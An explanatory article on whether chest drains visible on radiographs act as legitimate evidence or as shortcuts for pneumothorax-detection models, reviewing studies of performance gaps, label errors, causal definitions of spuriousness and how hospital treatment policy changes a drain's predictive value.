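# Treatment markers in diagnosis models: clinical evidence or shortcut?

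## What is a treatment marker, and why do diagnosis models see it?

A diagnosis model is a computer program that estimates whether a patient has a disease now or will soon be diagnosed with it. It uses hospital data such as radiographs, blood results, notes and drug orders. Hospitals collect these data while treating patients, so the data also contain traces of the treatment, called treatment markers. Examples include a plastic tube running between two ribs on a chest radiograph, or a line in an electronic record showing that a doctor ordered an antibiotic at 14:10.

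Treatment markers tend to predict disease because clinicians mostly treat people they believe to be ill, but whether a model should use them is a harder question. The standard example in medical imaging is the chest drain in patients with a pneumothorax. Kina and Petersen (2026) call the drain a "treatment artifact" in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*.

### Pneumothorax and the chest drain

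A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall. The air can get in through a wound or a tear in the lung's surface. The lung, which normally fills its side of the chest, then pulls away from the wall and can collapse. Some people never notice it, but it can also make the circulation fail within minutes.

The main sign of a pneumothorax on a radiograph is the edge of the lung. *Spontaneous Pneumothorax* (Jain, Kandula and colleagues, 2025) describes a visible line, separated from the chest wall by a dark space without the lung's usual fine markings. The line can be faint, and in a patient lying flat the only clue may be an unusually deep, dark angle at the base of the chest. Skin folds, large air-filled cysts and overlying catheters can imitate this line. *Demystifying the persistent pneumothorax* notes that portable radiographs, which staff take at the bedside of patients too sick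 to stand, are even harder to read.

A chest drain is a tube that a clinician puts through the chest wall to let air or fluid out. On a radiograph it is usually a long bright stripe, far easier to spot than the lung edge. The *BTS clinical statement on pleural procedures* (British Thoracic Society, 2023) lists many uses for chest drains: pneumothorax that other treatments have failed to fix, large collections of fluid, infection, bleeding after injury, and chest surgery.

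### From illness to labelled image

An invented patient, a 60-year-old man with emphysema, wakes with a sharp pain on the right side of his chest and cannot catch his breath. A doctor in the emergency department suspects a pneumothorax and orders a radiograph, which shows the lung edge well away from the ribs and no tubes. The radiologist reports a right pneumothorax, and the doctor puts in a drain.

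The British Thoracic Society says doctors should have a recent image before any procedure of this kind, to confirm that the patient needs it and on which side. The notable exception is tension pneumothorax, in which pressure builds up so dangerously that doctors treat on clinical signs alone. So ordinarily, somebody has already seen the pneumothorax before any image shows a drain.

The same statement advises a second radiograph to check the drain's position, so the man has one within a few hours. The lung has partly re-expanded, a rim of air remains, and the drain crosses the image. The radiologist writes something like "right chest drain in good position, small residual pneumothorax", which is accurate and tells the ward staff what they want to know. Years later, a research team turns the hospital's archive into a training set. The team's software finds the word "pneumothorax" in the report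 without a negation, so it labels the second image "pneumothorax", the same as the first.

The next morning, a third image shows the lung fully expanded. The drain is still in because the clinicians are waiting to be sure the air leak has stopped. The report mentions no remaining pneumothorax, and the software records a negative. A fourth image, taken after the drain is removed, shows neither air nor tube.

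This illness has produced only one image of the disease before treatment. If the lung had been slow to re-expand, there might have been five or six images showing both the disease and the drain. Repeated imaging is common in the public datasets. NIH-CXR14, a collection from the US National Institutes of Health, has 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, an average of between three and four each. A radiologist reviewed its test images for *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) and found that 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain.

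The man's images, together with drains that clinicians place for other reasons, give four kinds that are worth keeping apart.

| Kind of image | Lung edge with air outside it | Drain | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, untreated | present | absent | positive |
| Pneumothorax, treated but still present | present | present | positive |
| Pneumothorax resolved, drain still in place | absent | present | negative |
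| Drain placed for another reason | absent | present | negative |

Studies usually use a simpler grid. Kina and Petersen, for instance, sort images by whether the disease is present and whether a drain is present. This puts a patient whose pneumothorax has resolved in the same cell as a patient whose drain was placed for fluid. The two have quite different histories, but it may be impossible to tell them apart from the image alone.

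The categories in these rows are also less clear-cut than they look. Doctors may already know about an "untreated" pneumothorax, since they often decide to watch a small one, or draw the air off with a needle and leave no tube behind. A "treated" patient may still be in danger, and *Principles of diagnosis and management of traumatic pneumothorax* prints a radiograph of a pneumothorax caused by a blocked drain. Placing a drain for fluid can also let some air in. The British Thoracic Society describes this as common with indwelling pleural catheters, the long-term drains for fluid that keeps coming back, and says that the resulting small pneumothorax usually clears up without further treatment. An image like that belongs with the positives, even though the tube was inserted to drain fluid.

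### How a model learns from these labels

A radiograph classifier converts an image's pixels into a score, say between 0 and 1. During training, the software compares each score with the image's label and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error, over many thousands of images. Nothing in this procedure identifies which pixels show the disease. If a visible feature is correlated with the label, nothing in training keeps the model from using it, as Kina and Petersen point out. A bright tube that appears in most of the positive images is one such feature.

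The labels rarely come from a new reading of the image. For both NIH-CXR14 and CheXpert, another large public collection, the builders used language-processing software to extract them from radiologists' reports, according to *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022). For *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) had people sort the relevant report sentences into positive and negative, which should remove some of the software's mistakes. The label still means that a radiologist mentioned a pneumothorax in that report, whatever the report's purpose.

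Reports often mention the drain too, but labels that list only diseases omit it. Drains can still be identified from the reports or the images. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) gives instructions for extracting every chest drain from a report and recording whether it is correctly placed. The placement is "N/A" if the drain has been removed or the report doesn't give its position. For NIH-CXR14, whose labels omit drains, *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (2023) had non-experts mark the tubes on the images of 3,709 pneumothorax cases.

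### The measures

AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC depends on which diseased cases are in the test set. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found that it falls for pneumothorax models when cases with chest drains are excluded.

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the disease. The likelihood ratio of a finding is how many times as often it occurs in people with the disease as in people without it.

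Some real figures help. *Can Deep Learning Reliably Recognize Abnormality Patterns on Chest X-rays?* (2023) followed a detector through a month of routine work, in which 8 images, 0.8% of the total, showed a pneumothorax. Sensitivity was 0.875, so the detector caught seven of the eight. Specificity was 0.922, which sounds high, but among roughly 990 healthy images it means about 77 false alarms. Seven true alarms out of some 84 give a positive predictive value near 8%. The likelihood ratio was about 11, and it leads to the same place: a flag raised the odds of pneumothorax elevenfold, from under 1% to about 8%. (With only eight cases all of this is rough. The interval around the sensitivity ran from 0.54 to 0.99.)

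A drain also has a likelihood ratio. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) counts drains in the NIH-CXR14 test images and reports them in 1,692 of 2,665 images with pneumothorax (63%) and 10,494 of 22,931 without (46%). The likelihood ratio is therefore only 1.4, which would make a drain weak evidence of pneumothorax, but this figure is probably unreliable. A neural network trained only on images with pneumothorax labelled the drains in the images without it. When Pedersen and colleagues checked five images themselves, they found a drain in three that the network had marked as having none. The 63% also conflicts with the 80% that a radiologist counted in the same test set.

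If the share of pneumothorax patients with a drain stays at 63%, the strength of the evidence depends entirely on how often clinicians use drains for other things. If only 2% of patients without a pneumothorax had a drain, for example, the ratio would be above 30.

### Shortcut and leakage

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails, or is useless, in the setting where the model is meant to work. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues define it a little differently, as a spurious correlation between an artifact in the image and the diagnostic label. Their examples include chest drains, pen marks on photographs of skin lesions, and the position of patients in COVID-19 scans. The drain fits this list slightly awkwardly because, unlike a pen mark, it is a treatment, put in because of what was happening in that patient's chest.

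Leakage is information in a model's inputs that it would not have, or should not rely on, when its prediction is needed. Suppose a hospital wants a model to pick out pneumothorax in people who have just arrived in the emergency department. At that moment the patient from the example has no drain. A model that learned from his second image has learned partly from something that comes into existence only after the question is settled. (Leakage takes several forms, and a clinician's earlier conclusion is only one of them.)

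Neither problem is limited to images. Many models are built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from hospital records. Those records contain antibiotic orders, which often mean that a doctor already suspects infection. A prescription for a drug that lowers blood pressure often means that a doctor has diagnosed high blood pressure. But either marker can appear for another reason, as with the drain placed for fluid. Surgeons also give antibiotics to prevent infection, and some blood-pressure drugs also treat migraine.

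### The disagreement

One view is that a chest drain is evidence, and any competent reader would use it. A radiologist who sees one knows that a colleague had a reason to put it there, and looks harder for a leftover rim of air. On this view, a model made to ignore the drain would read the image worse than a person would.

There is some support for this in how people read scans. *CheXthought* (2026), a dataset of written reasoning about chest radiographs, finds that annotators who referred to the clinical context were right somewhat more often than those who did not (29.4% against 24.9%), and that pneumothorax was among the findings where context helped most. The support is thin, though, because the context was mainly written history and the reason for the scan, and image by image it helped in 29.4% of cases and hurt in 26.7%. *CheXthought* also attributes the benefit in pneumothorax to scan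 requests that frequently name or strongly imply the diagnosis, in which case the annotator was partly relying on someone else's diagnosis.

Opponents make a similar point when they object that a drain only shows clinicians what clinicians did. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call it a "healthcare process variable" with no causal link to the diagnosis of pneumothorax. They worry more that a model that does best on patients with drains is helping the patients for whom a missed diagnosis would matter least, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign. Graf and colleagues built a system to find pneumothoraces that radiologists had overlooked, and it skips every patient with a drain. They reasoned that the clinicians must already know of a pneumothorax or some other problem in the space around the lung.

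## What do studies of chest drains show, and what do they leave undecided?

Both sides of this dispute assume that models use the drain. Most of the research on whether they do dates from 2019 to 2024 and tests models from those years, so it is more useful as a history of what went wrong with public datasets than as a guide to current products.

### The gap

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied the errors of a model that another researcher had trained on NIH-CXR14. The model was a copy of CheXNet, a widely imitated radiograph classifier. A radiologist reviewing the errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then marked the pneumothorax cases as drained or undrained, and the team calculated the AUROC for each group. It was 0.94 for drained cases and 0.77 for undrained ones, compared with 0.87 overall. This means the model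 ranked an undrained pneumothorax below an image without the disease 23% of the time, and a drained one 6% of the time.

The gap also appears at a fixed threshold: even when the model flagged half of all images without pneumothorax, it missed 15% of undrained cases and only 1% of drained ones. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also report a positive predictive value of 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without. That comparison is weaker evidence because positive predictive value rises with the number of diseased cases in a group, and most of the cases had drains.

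Majkowska and colleagues found a similar result in *Chest radiograph interpretation with deep learning models* (2020). Graf and colleagues report that over 70% of the pneumothorax cases in that study had drains, and that the model's sensitivity dropped by 13.2% on data without drains. They then ran two publicly available models on the same test set, whose labels radiologists had checked. CheXNet's AUROC was 0.914 for cases with drains and 0.816 for cases without, and the other model's was 0.858 and 0.787.

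Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues trained models on CheXpert and tested them on CheXpert and NIH-CXR14. Each test had 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 without, and only the share of pneumothorax cases with a drain changed. With 24,000 training images, the AUROC on CheXpert was 0.85 when every case had a drain and 0.77 when none did. On NIH-CXR14, the corresponding values were 0.81 and 0.66. More training data improved results both with and without drains but did not close the gap, which was already present with 4,000 images.

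None of the images without pneumothorax in these tests had a drain. A model that could detect only drains would therefore have scored close to 1 on the drained cases and 0.5, no better than guessing, on the undrained ones. The real models scored well above 0.5 on the undrained cases, so they had learned something about the disease, even if they also used the drain.

*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) closely reproduced the original NIH-CXR14 result using drain labels from a neural network trained on a different hospital's images and reports. This is a useful check on the radiologist's labels, though it reuses the NIH-CXR14 images.

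### When the drain points the wrong way

A more demanding test uses images that show a drain without the disease or the disease without a drain. *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent* (Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues, 2020) tested CheXNet and a second model, both trained on public data, on 6,434 radiographs of patients lying flat, 1,652 of them with a pneumothorax. When the models had to separate undrained pneumothoraces from drained patients without one, they could not tell the two groups apart at all. When they had to separate large drained pneumothoraces from undrained patients without the disease, so that the drain pointed to the correct answer, CheXNet's AUROC reached 0.875.

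This is stronger evidence of reliance than a gap between drained and undrained cases. The pneumothoraces in the first comparison were hard to detect partly because they had no drain, but the comparison with undrained patients used the same pneumothoraces. The results differed because the comparison group of patients without pneumothorax was different.

In a follow-up, *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021), the Munich group and the manufacturer Siemens Healthineers tested ways of reducing the problem, using 3,062 images from the same collection. Their "Algorithm 1" had an AUROC of 0.767 for drained cases and 0.601 for undrained ones. "Algorithm 2" also learned where the pneumothorax was, from expert-checked outlines of the air in every positive training image. Its AUROC was 0.892 for drained cases and 0.831 for undrained ones.

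The outlines probably helped, but Algorithm 2 was also trained on images from more hospitals, including a small number of images from the hospital that supplied the test set. Algorithm 1 already had outlines for 47% of its positive images and still did badly on patients without drains.

### Models with little or no gap

The main contrary result comes from *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021), which tested a commercial product, Annalise CXR, on 2,557 studies from Australia and the United States. Three chest radiologists labelled each study, with access to earlier and later images, reports and any CT reports. The AUROC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981 overall and 0.986 in patients without drains. For tension pneumothorax, the most dangerous kind, it was 0.997 overall and 0.998 in patients without drains.

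The result is encouraging for undrained patients, but it rests on 65 simple and 39 tension pneumothoraces without drains. Seah and colleagues compared the undrained group with the whole test set rather than with the drained group, which makes any difference look smaller. They also removed all drained images from the undrained comparison, including those without pneumothorax, so it did not test whether a drain alone triggers a false alarm. The test images came from the same population as the training images.

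Annalise.ai, the developer, funded the study, and nine of the study's eleven authors were employed by or seconded to the company. The other two, including Oakden-Rayner, lead author of the original drain study, declared no competing interests.

Seah and colleagues credit the result to training on 124 labelled findings, including drains. A model trained to report drains separately should be less likely to treat them as part of a pneumothorax. Their evidence is that the largest drop, to 0.968, came in patients who were not upright, the only subgroup without its own training label. They rightly call this evidence circumstantial, since pneumothorax is harder to detect in those patients anyway.

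Graf and colleagues, most of whom worked at IBM, also reported a system that performed almost as well on cases without drains (0.948) as on cases with them (0.960). One of its components, which examined the whole lung area, scored 0.941 on both groups. Another, which examined only patches at the top and bottom of the lungs, scored 0.946 with drains and 0.878 without. The test included only 39 pneumothoraces without drains, so by a standard approximation each score for that group could be off by about 0.05 in either direction.

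### What a drain does to the score

In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) trained models on NIH-CXR14 and CheXpert and found that pneumothorax scores were consistently higher when a drain was present, in both men and women. This was also true of patients without pneumothorax, but that result comes only from CheXpert, because NIH-CXR14 had no drain labels for such patients.

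Drains may also explain why these models perform differently in men and women. In the CheXpert sample, about half of the pneumothorax patients of each sex had a drain. Among patients without pneumothorax, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had one. A drain was therefore stronger evidence of pneumothorax in women (likelihood ratio about 3.4) than in men (about 2.2). A model that relied on drains would give misleadingly high scores to more men than women. When Olesen and colleagues made the share of patients with drains the same for both sexes in the test set, the difference in AUROC was no longer statistically significant.

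They conclude that drains cause much of the difference between the sexes, but note that other illnesses could contribute. Drains may not be the whole cause, because Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues also found higher AUROCs in women in tests where no patient without pneumothorax had a drain.

The newest evidence, from August 2026, concerns MedCLIP, a model trained on both radiographs and medical text. Pedersen and colleagues left its image-reading part unchanged and trained 17 simple classifiers on its successive stages to see where information about the disease emerged. The final classifier had an AUROC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without, a much smaller gap than in the early studies. Pedersen and colleagues also mention earlier work in which six models of this general type all performed better on images with drains.

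Pedersen and colleagues found that, among images without pneumothorax, predictions were more confident when a drain was present. Olesen and colleagues saw a similar-looking pattern in the predicted probability of pneumothorax, but Pedersen and colleagues measured confidence as the distance of the prediction from 0.5. On that measure, a predicted probability near 0 also counts as confident. The higher confidence with drains could therefore mean that drains pushed predictions towards the wrong answer, or further towards the right one.

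Confidence rose sharply in the late stages of the network, which is another possible sign of a shortcut because an earlier experiment with artificial marks had shown that small, local cues tend to have their effect there. But confidence also rose late for undrained pneumothoraces, and the edge of a lung is a local cue too, so the late rise may not indicate a shortcut.

The pneumothorax test set was large, at 25,596 images. Its weak point was the unreliable machine-made drain labels on images without pneumothorax.

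The table gives the AUROCs. The tests differ in their patients, labels and comparison groups, so the gap within a row is more informative than differences between rows.

| Study and model | All cases | With drains | Without drains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, CheXNet copy | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Graf and colleagues, CheXNet | 0.895 | 0.914 | 0.816 |
| Graf and colleagues, own system | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.948 |
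| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, tested on CheXpert | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, tested on NIH-CXR14 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Rueckel and colleagues, Algorithm 1 | 0.726 | 0.767 | 0.601 |
| Rueckel and colleagues, Algorithm 2 | 0.877 | 0.892 | 0.831 |
| Seah and colleagues, simple pneumothorax | 0.981 | not reported | 0.986 |
| Pedersen and colleagues, MedCLIP | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.812 |

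### Other explanations for the gap

A model could do better on patients with drains without using the drain, if their pneumothoraces were larger or easier to detect. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that radiologists often miss small untreated pneumothoraces, which may have exaggerated the gap between patients with and without drains.

In the first Munich study, CheXNet detected large pneumothoraces better than small ones, with an AUROC of 0.722 for those under 1 cm wide and 0.818 for those over 2 cm. But in the second study, drains were about equally common at every size. Among patients with a pneumothorax on one side, 75% had a drain when it was under 1 cm, 78% when it was between 1 and 2 cm, and 72% when it was over 2 cm. Size is therefore unlikely to explain the gap in that hospital. It could still matter elsewhere, and width is only one part of how obvious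 a pneumothorax is.

Label errors are harder to rule out. Some of the undrained "pneumothorax" images in NIH-CXR14 may show no pneumothorax, because the software misread the report, and even a perfect model would rank those images no better than chance. If Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' model were as good on undrained cases as on drained ones, about 39% of the undrained labels would have to be wrong to lower its AUROC from 0.94 to 0.77. That rate seems too high for label errors to explain the whole gap, but a rate of 10% would explain about a quarter of it.

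Graf and colleagues' test is a partial check because radiologists had reviewed its labels. CheXNet still had a gap of 0.10 in this test, compared with 0.17 in the original study. Better labels may explain some of the decrease, but the two studies also used different images.

Label errors among the drained images can have the opposite effect. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings of positive labels on images taken after treatment. If the air has gone and only the drain remains, a model can match the label only by using the drain or something associated with it, so it scores well for the behaviour the test is meant to expose. Conversely, Rueckel and colleagues warn that a drained patient labelled negative may still have a little air that is not visible on the image. A high score for that patient would count as a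 false alarm, even though the patient has a pneumothorax.

The drain labels are uncertain as well. Estimates of how many NIH-CXR14 pneumothorax images contain a drain range from under half in Olesen and colleagues' sample to 80% in the original study. The original study's figures are also slightly inconsistent. If the researchers compared pneumothorax images with and without drains against the same set of images without pneumothorax, the overall AUROC should be the average of the two groups' AUROCs, weighted by group size. With drains in 80% of pneumothorax images, that average is 0.91, but the reported figure is 0.87, which would match a share closer to 59%. Random errors in the drain labels would mix the two groups and usually make the gap between their AUROCs look smaller, so they are unlikely to have created it.

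There is good evidence that the older models rely on chest drains. The size of the disease does not easily explain the results for mismatched patients or the higher scores in drained patients without pneumothorax. These findings are not proof, because drained patients tend to be sicker and may have other abnormalities, and a tube can be mistaken for the edge of a lung, much as a skin fold or the edge of a rib can. A cleaner experiment would add or remove a drain in an image and leave everything else unchanged. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues proposed work of this kind in 2022.

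### Why a gap does not settle the matter

Even if such an experiment proved that a model relies on drains, the model would not necessarily be wrong to do so. In the second Munich study, 75% of patients with a pneumothorax on one side had a drain, compared with 13% of patients without a pneumothorax, so a drain had a likelihood ratio of about 6. A model that estimated the probability of disease correctly for those patients would normally score a drained patient higher than an otherwise similar undrained one, even though some drained patients would not have the disease. Higher scores in drained patients without pneumothorax are therefore consistent with both a harmful shortcut and sensible use of evidence.

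The gap in AUROC doesn't settle the question either, because a model that uses any informative sign will tend to do better on patients who have it. For example, CheXNet did better on wide pneumothoraces than on narrow ones, though no one considers width a shortcut.

A smaller gap also doesn't always mean a better model. A developer could close the gap in the original study by making the model worse on drained patients until both groups had an AUROC of 0.77, but this wouldn't help undrained patients. Algorithm 2 in the second Munich study still has a gap of 0.06, but it is much better on undrained patients than Algorithm 1, which matters more than the gap to someone whose pneumothorax nobody has found yet.

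The gap does show that a single overall AUROC can mislead. Using the original study's results for cases with and without drains, and the same patients without pneumothorax, the same model would have an overall AUROC of 0.91 if 80% of cases had drains and 0.80 if only 20% did. A hospital that wants to find untreated pneumothoraces needs the AUROC for cases without drains, whether or not the model uses drains.

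Unlike the width of the air, a drain is there because a clinician acted. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the drain spurious for that reason, but that is a claim about cause and effect, and comparing AUROCs cannot test it.

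## Does causal direction decide whether the marker is spurious?

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues wrote that the drain has no causal link to the diagnosis of pneumothorax. But the disease and the drain are causally linked in the ordinary sense, because doctors insert the drain to treat the disease. A causal graph, a diagram in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, would show this as an arrow from pneumothorax to the drain.

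### The graph

A pneumothorax directly makes the edge of the lung visible on the radiograph. It leads to a drain through a longer causal chain, in which pain and breathlessness make a doctor suspect the disease and put in a drain. In most patients, the lung edge on the first image is also part of this chain, because seeing it convinces the doctor.

Causal direction doesn't distinguish the lung edge from the drain, because both are effects of the disease. If a cue were spurious whenever it did not cause the disease, both would be spurious, along with nearly everything else a radiologist looks for. Both would be good cues if the rule were instead that a good cue is one the disease causes.

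Diagnosis normally works back from effects to a cause. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call this "anticausal" prediction and use "causal" for predicting an effect from its cause. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization* (2020) compares patterns in a brain scan to symptoms such as the tremor that a motion sensor picks up in Parkinson's disease. By that standard a drain is also a symptom, although it is there because a doctor inserted it.

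Castro and colleagues give a practical test for causal direction, asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image first. Editing a photograph of a mole can't change a laboratory's diagnosis of the tissue, so predicting that diagnosis from the photograph is anticausal. But editing could change the opinion of a doctor who judges the mole from the same photograph, so predicting that opinion is causal.

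For pneumothorax, the causal direction between image and label depends on where the label came from. Editing the radiograph would not change a label taken from a CT scan, but erasing the lung edge might well change one taken from the radiologist's report, as in the large public datasets. Castro and colleagues single out reports as a hard case because radiologists also draw on blood tests and other results not in the image. A radiologist who knows that a patient had a drain put in for a pneumothorax may mention the condition even if this image barely shows it. The drain looks the same whichever source the label comes from. Castro and colleagues use causal direction to judge whether unlabelled images can help in training and what kinds of mismatch between hospitals to expect, which are different questions from whether a model should use a cue.

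A realistic graph needs more arrows, because doctors also put in drains for other problems, some of which tend to occur with pneumothorax. A stab wound, for example, can let air into the chest and also cause bleeding, and the doctor may put in the drain to remove the blood. The wound is then a common cause of the pneumothorax and the drain. Statisticians would call it a confounder, and would call the part of the correlation it produces spurious. A hospital archive contains both this part and the part produced by doctors treating pneumothorax with drains, and the two usually can't be separated using the image.

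The drain also affects the pneumothorax, because it lets the air out. On any image taken after the procedure, the drain is therefore both an effect of the earlier pneumothorax and one of the causes of whether the patient still has one. Under a strict rule that models should use only causes, a model could use the drain on a follow-up image, but as a sign that the pneumothorax is going away, whereas the older classifiers gave drained patients higher scores.

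### Definitions that don't fit the drain

The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes spurious correlations in several ways. The first is the statistician's "correlations that do not imply causation", which it attributes to either coincidence or an outside variable. The relationship between pneumothorax and drains is mostly due to neither.

Ye and colleagues' formal definition describes a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label. That is untrue of the drain, which is far more common in patients with a pneumothorax. In their example, the attribute also appears with more than one label. Drains do too, but so does every imperfect sign, including an apparent lung edge, which can turn out to be a skin fold.

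Their abstract also describes these correlations as ones that "tend to change with shifts in real-world data distributions", meaning that they hold in one dataset and weaken or vanish in another. This description is more likely to fit the drain, and it doesn't depend on causal direction.

Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, combine the two ideas. They say spurious correlations are mostly due to confounders "and not due to true causal relations", but they define them as correlations that fail under natural changes in the data, such as a stop sign having chipped edges but not being green. They also treat prediction as anticausal, meaning that the labels cause the data, so in their graph an effect of the disease can be what a model should use.

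*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) aims for models to use "causally relevant features rather than confounding signals", which raises the same difficulty. The drain is causally related to the disease, yet such work usually sets out to remove features of this kind.

Clever Hans, in that title, was a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he was responding to the questioners' facial expressions and failed when he couldn't see a face. Researchers now use his name for any model that relies on unintended cues instead of the relevant features. The drain is a similar cue, because it also comes from people who already knew the answer, in this case the clinicians treating the patient. But "unintended" refers to what the developer wanted, so the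 term doesn't help a developer who is still deciding whether to let the model use the drain.

Asking whether a cue makes clinical sense doesn't help either. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of errors compiled with 92 experts, gives glove colour as an example of a spurious cue in surgical video. A reviewer looking only for clinically implausible cues would catch glove colour but miss a drain in a patient with a pneumothorax, because the drain makes clinical sense. The definition the paper uses is again about patterns that are not robust or do not generalize.

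Other researchers classify the drain as spurious from the start. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wanted to find unwanted cues automatically before training a pneumothorax classifier to ignore them. They had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, score 120 visual features from an existing radiograph model. They presented each feature as a row of images with the relevant area highlighted.

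One version of its instructions listed chest drains as spurious and the lung edge as genuine evidence. The other version didn't mention drains, but defined a spurious cue as something "not itself evidence of pneumothorax" that happens to correlate with the label in a particular dataset, and gave medical devices as an example. With this version, the language model gave a spuriousness score of 9 out of 10 to a feature that marked drains.

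This definition is wrong in general, because in most hospitals a drain is evidence of pneumothorax, but it is right for the data that Fel and colleagues used. Their training set had 576 patients with both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 with neither, so the drain alone gave the correct label every time. Castro and colleagues warn that selecting cases by both image and label, as curated benchmarks may do, can create spurious associations, as Fel and colleagues did on purpose.

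The test set had 25 patients in each of the four combinations of disease and drain. Drains were therefore as common with the disease as without it, which gave them a likelihood ratio of 1 and made them non-predictive in that test. After ordinary training, the classifier was right for 33.3% of patients in the group where it did worst, compared with 56.0% after training on balanced data. With 25 patients in a group, either figure could easily be off by 10 points or more. The experiment shows that a classifier can come to depend on the drain when nothing in its training discourages it, but it cannot show that the drain is worthless in a hospital, because the researchers made it non-predictive by how they chose the test patients.

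### Four other meanings of "spurious"

Machine learning researchers rarely define spurious correlations in terms of causation. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found that only 12 (4%) used a causal definition. Far more often, researchers objected to a correlation for other reasons, which Bell and Wang sort into four groups: it would not generalize to new data (126 papers), it was irrelevant to the task (104), it was harmful (80), or the model used something that a person would not (53). Some papers fall into more than one group.

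The drain does well on the last of these, since radiologists do pay attention to drains.

Whether the drain is relevant depends on how one words the task. It is relevant if the model's job is to estimate, from everything in the image, whether the patient has a pneumothorax, but if the job is to find air outside the lung, the drain is a different object that happens to be nearby. Bell and Wang make a similar point with a photograph from ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. It shows a person holding up a fish, and its label is "tench". Only the fish counts as relevant, because the list of possible labels has no entry for anglers or people. Drains are in much the same position in datasets whose labels name diseases but not devices.

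A real correlation can also do harm. Bell and Wang give the example of software that detects online abuse. Abusive posts mention minority groups particularly often, and software that uses this fact penalizes people who mention those groups innocently. Similarly, a model that treats the absence of a drain as evidence against pneumothorax will give lower scores to patients without drains, including those whose pneumothorax nobody has found.

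Poor generalization is the most common complaint and probably the most useful one here, but it is usually made with too little detail. Bell and Wang observe that researchers rarely specify which new data they mean, and that no correlation could hold in every conceivable dataset. They also describe a correlation that is useful even though it is spurious by the textbook definition. The range of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phases of the moon, so each reliably predicts the other although neither affects the other, and there is no reason to expect that to change.

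Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness depends largely on the intentions of the developer or user. That seems right for relevance and harm, but how much a correlation changes from one hospital to another is a fact that researchers can measure.

### Treatment policy

The lung edge appears because air separates the lung from the chest wall, which happens by the same physical process in every hospital. The drain appears only if a clinician decides to place one, and clinicians don't all make the same decision.

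"Treatment policy" here means how likely clinicians in a given place and period are to treat patients with and without the disease. For drains, this means the share of pneumothorax patients who have one and the share of other patients who do, the two numbers that make up the likelihood ratio. The first share falls if a hospital starts to watch small pneumothoraces instead of draining them, and the second rises if it opens a chest surgery unit. Neither change affects how a pneumothorax looks on a radiograph.

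The likelihood ratio varied between samples in the drain studies. It was about 6 in the second Munich study, but about 3.4 for women and 2.2 for men in the CheXpert sample that Olesen and colleagues used. Some of this difference may come from how the researchers chose and labelled the images rather than from how doctors treated the patients.

An invented example shows how much the policy matters. Two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a pneumothorax. Hospital A drains most of its pneumothoraces and seldom uses drains for anything else. Hospital B monitors many of its pneumothoraces without draining them, and has a busy surgical unit that uses drains for other reasons.

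| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumothorax who have a drain | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Other patients who have a drain | 18 of 900 (2%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Likelihood ratio of a drain | 30 | 3 |
| Chance of pneumothorax if there is a drain | 60 of 78 (77%) | 30 of 120 (25%) |
| Chance of pneumothorax if there is no drain | 40 of 922 (4.3%) | 70 of 880 (8.0%) |

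Suppose a model trained on hospital A's records uses only the drain. In hospital B, it will give drained patients a 77% chance of pneumothorax when the true figure is 25%, and undrained patients a 4.3% chance when the true figure is 8.0%. The second error is smaller but may matter more, because 70 of hospital B's 100 pneumothoraces are in undrained patients, whose risk the model underestimates by about half. The model also ranks patients less accurately in hospital B, where the AUROC of the drain alone is 0.60, compared with 0.79 in hospital A.

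Adding the lung edge reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose an undrained patient's image shows a faint line that, in both hospitals, is five times as common in patients with a pneumothorax as in those without one. Assume too that the line is equally common with and without a drain, both among patients who have the disease and among those who don't. The patient's true chance of pneumothorax in hospital B is then 30%. A model that still weighs the missing drain as it learned to from hospital A's records would estimate 18%.

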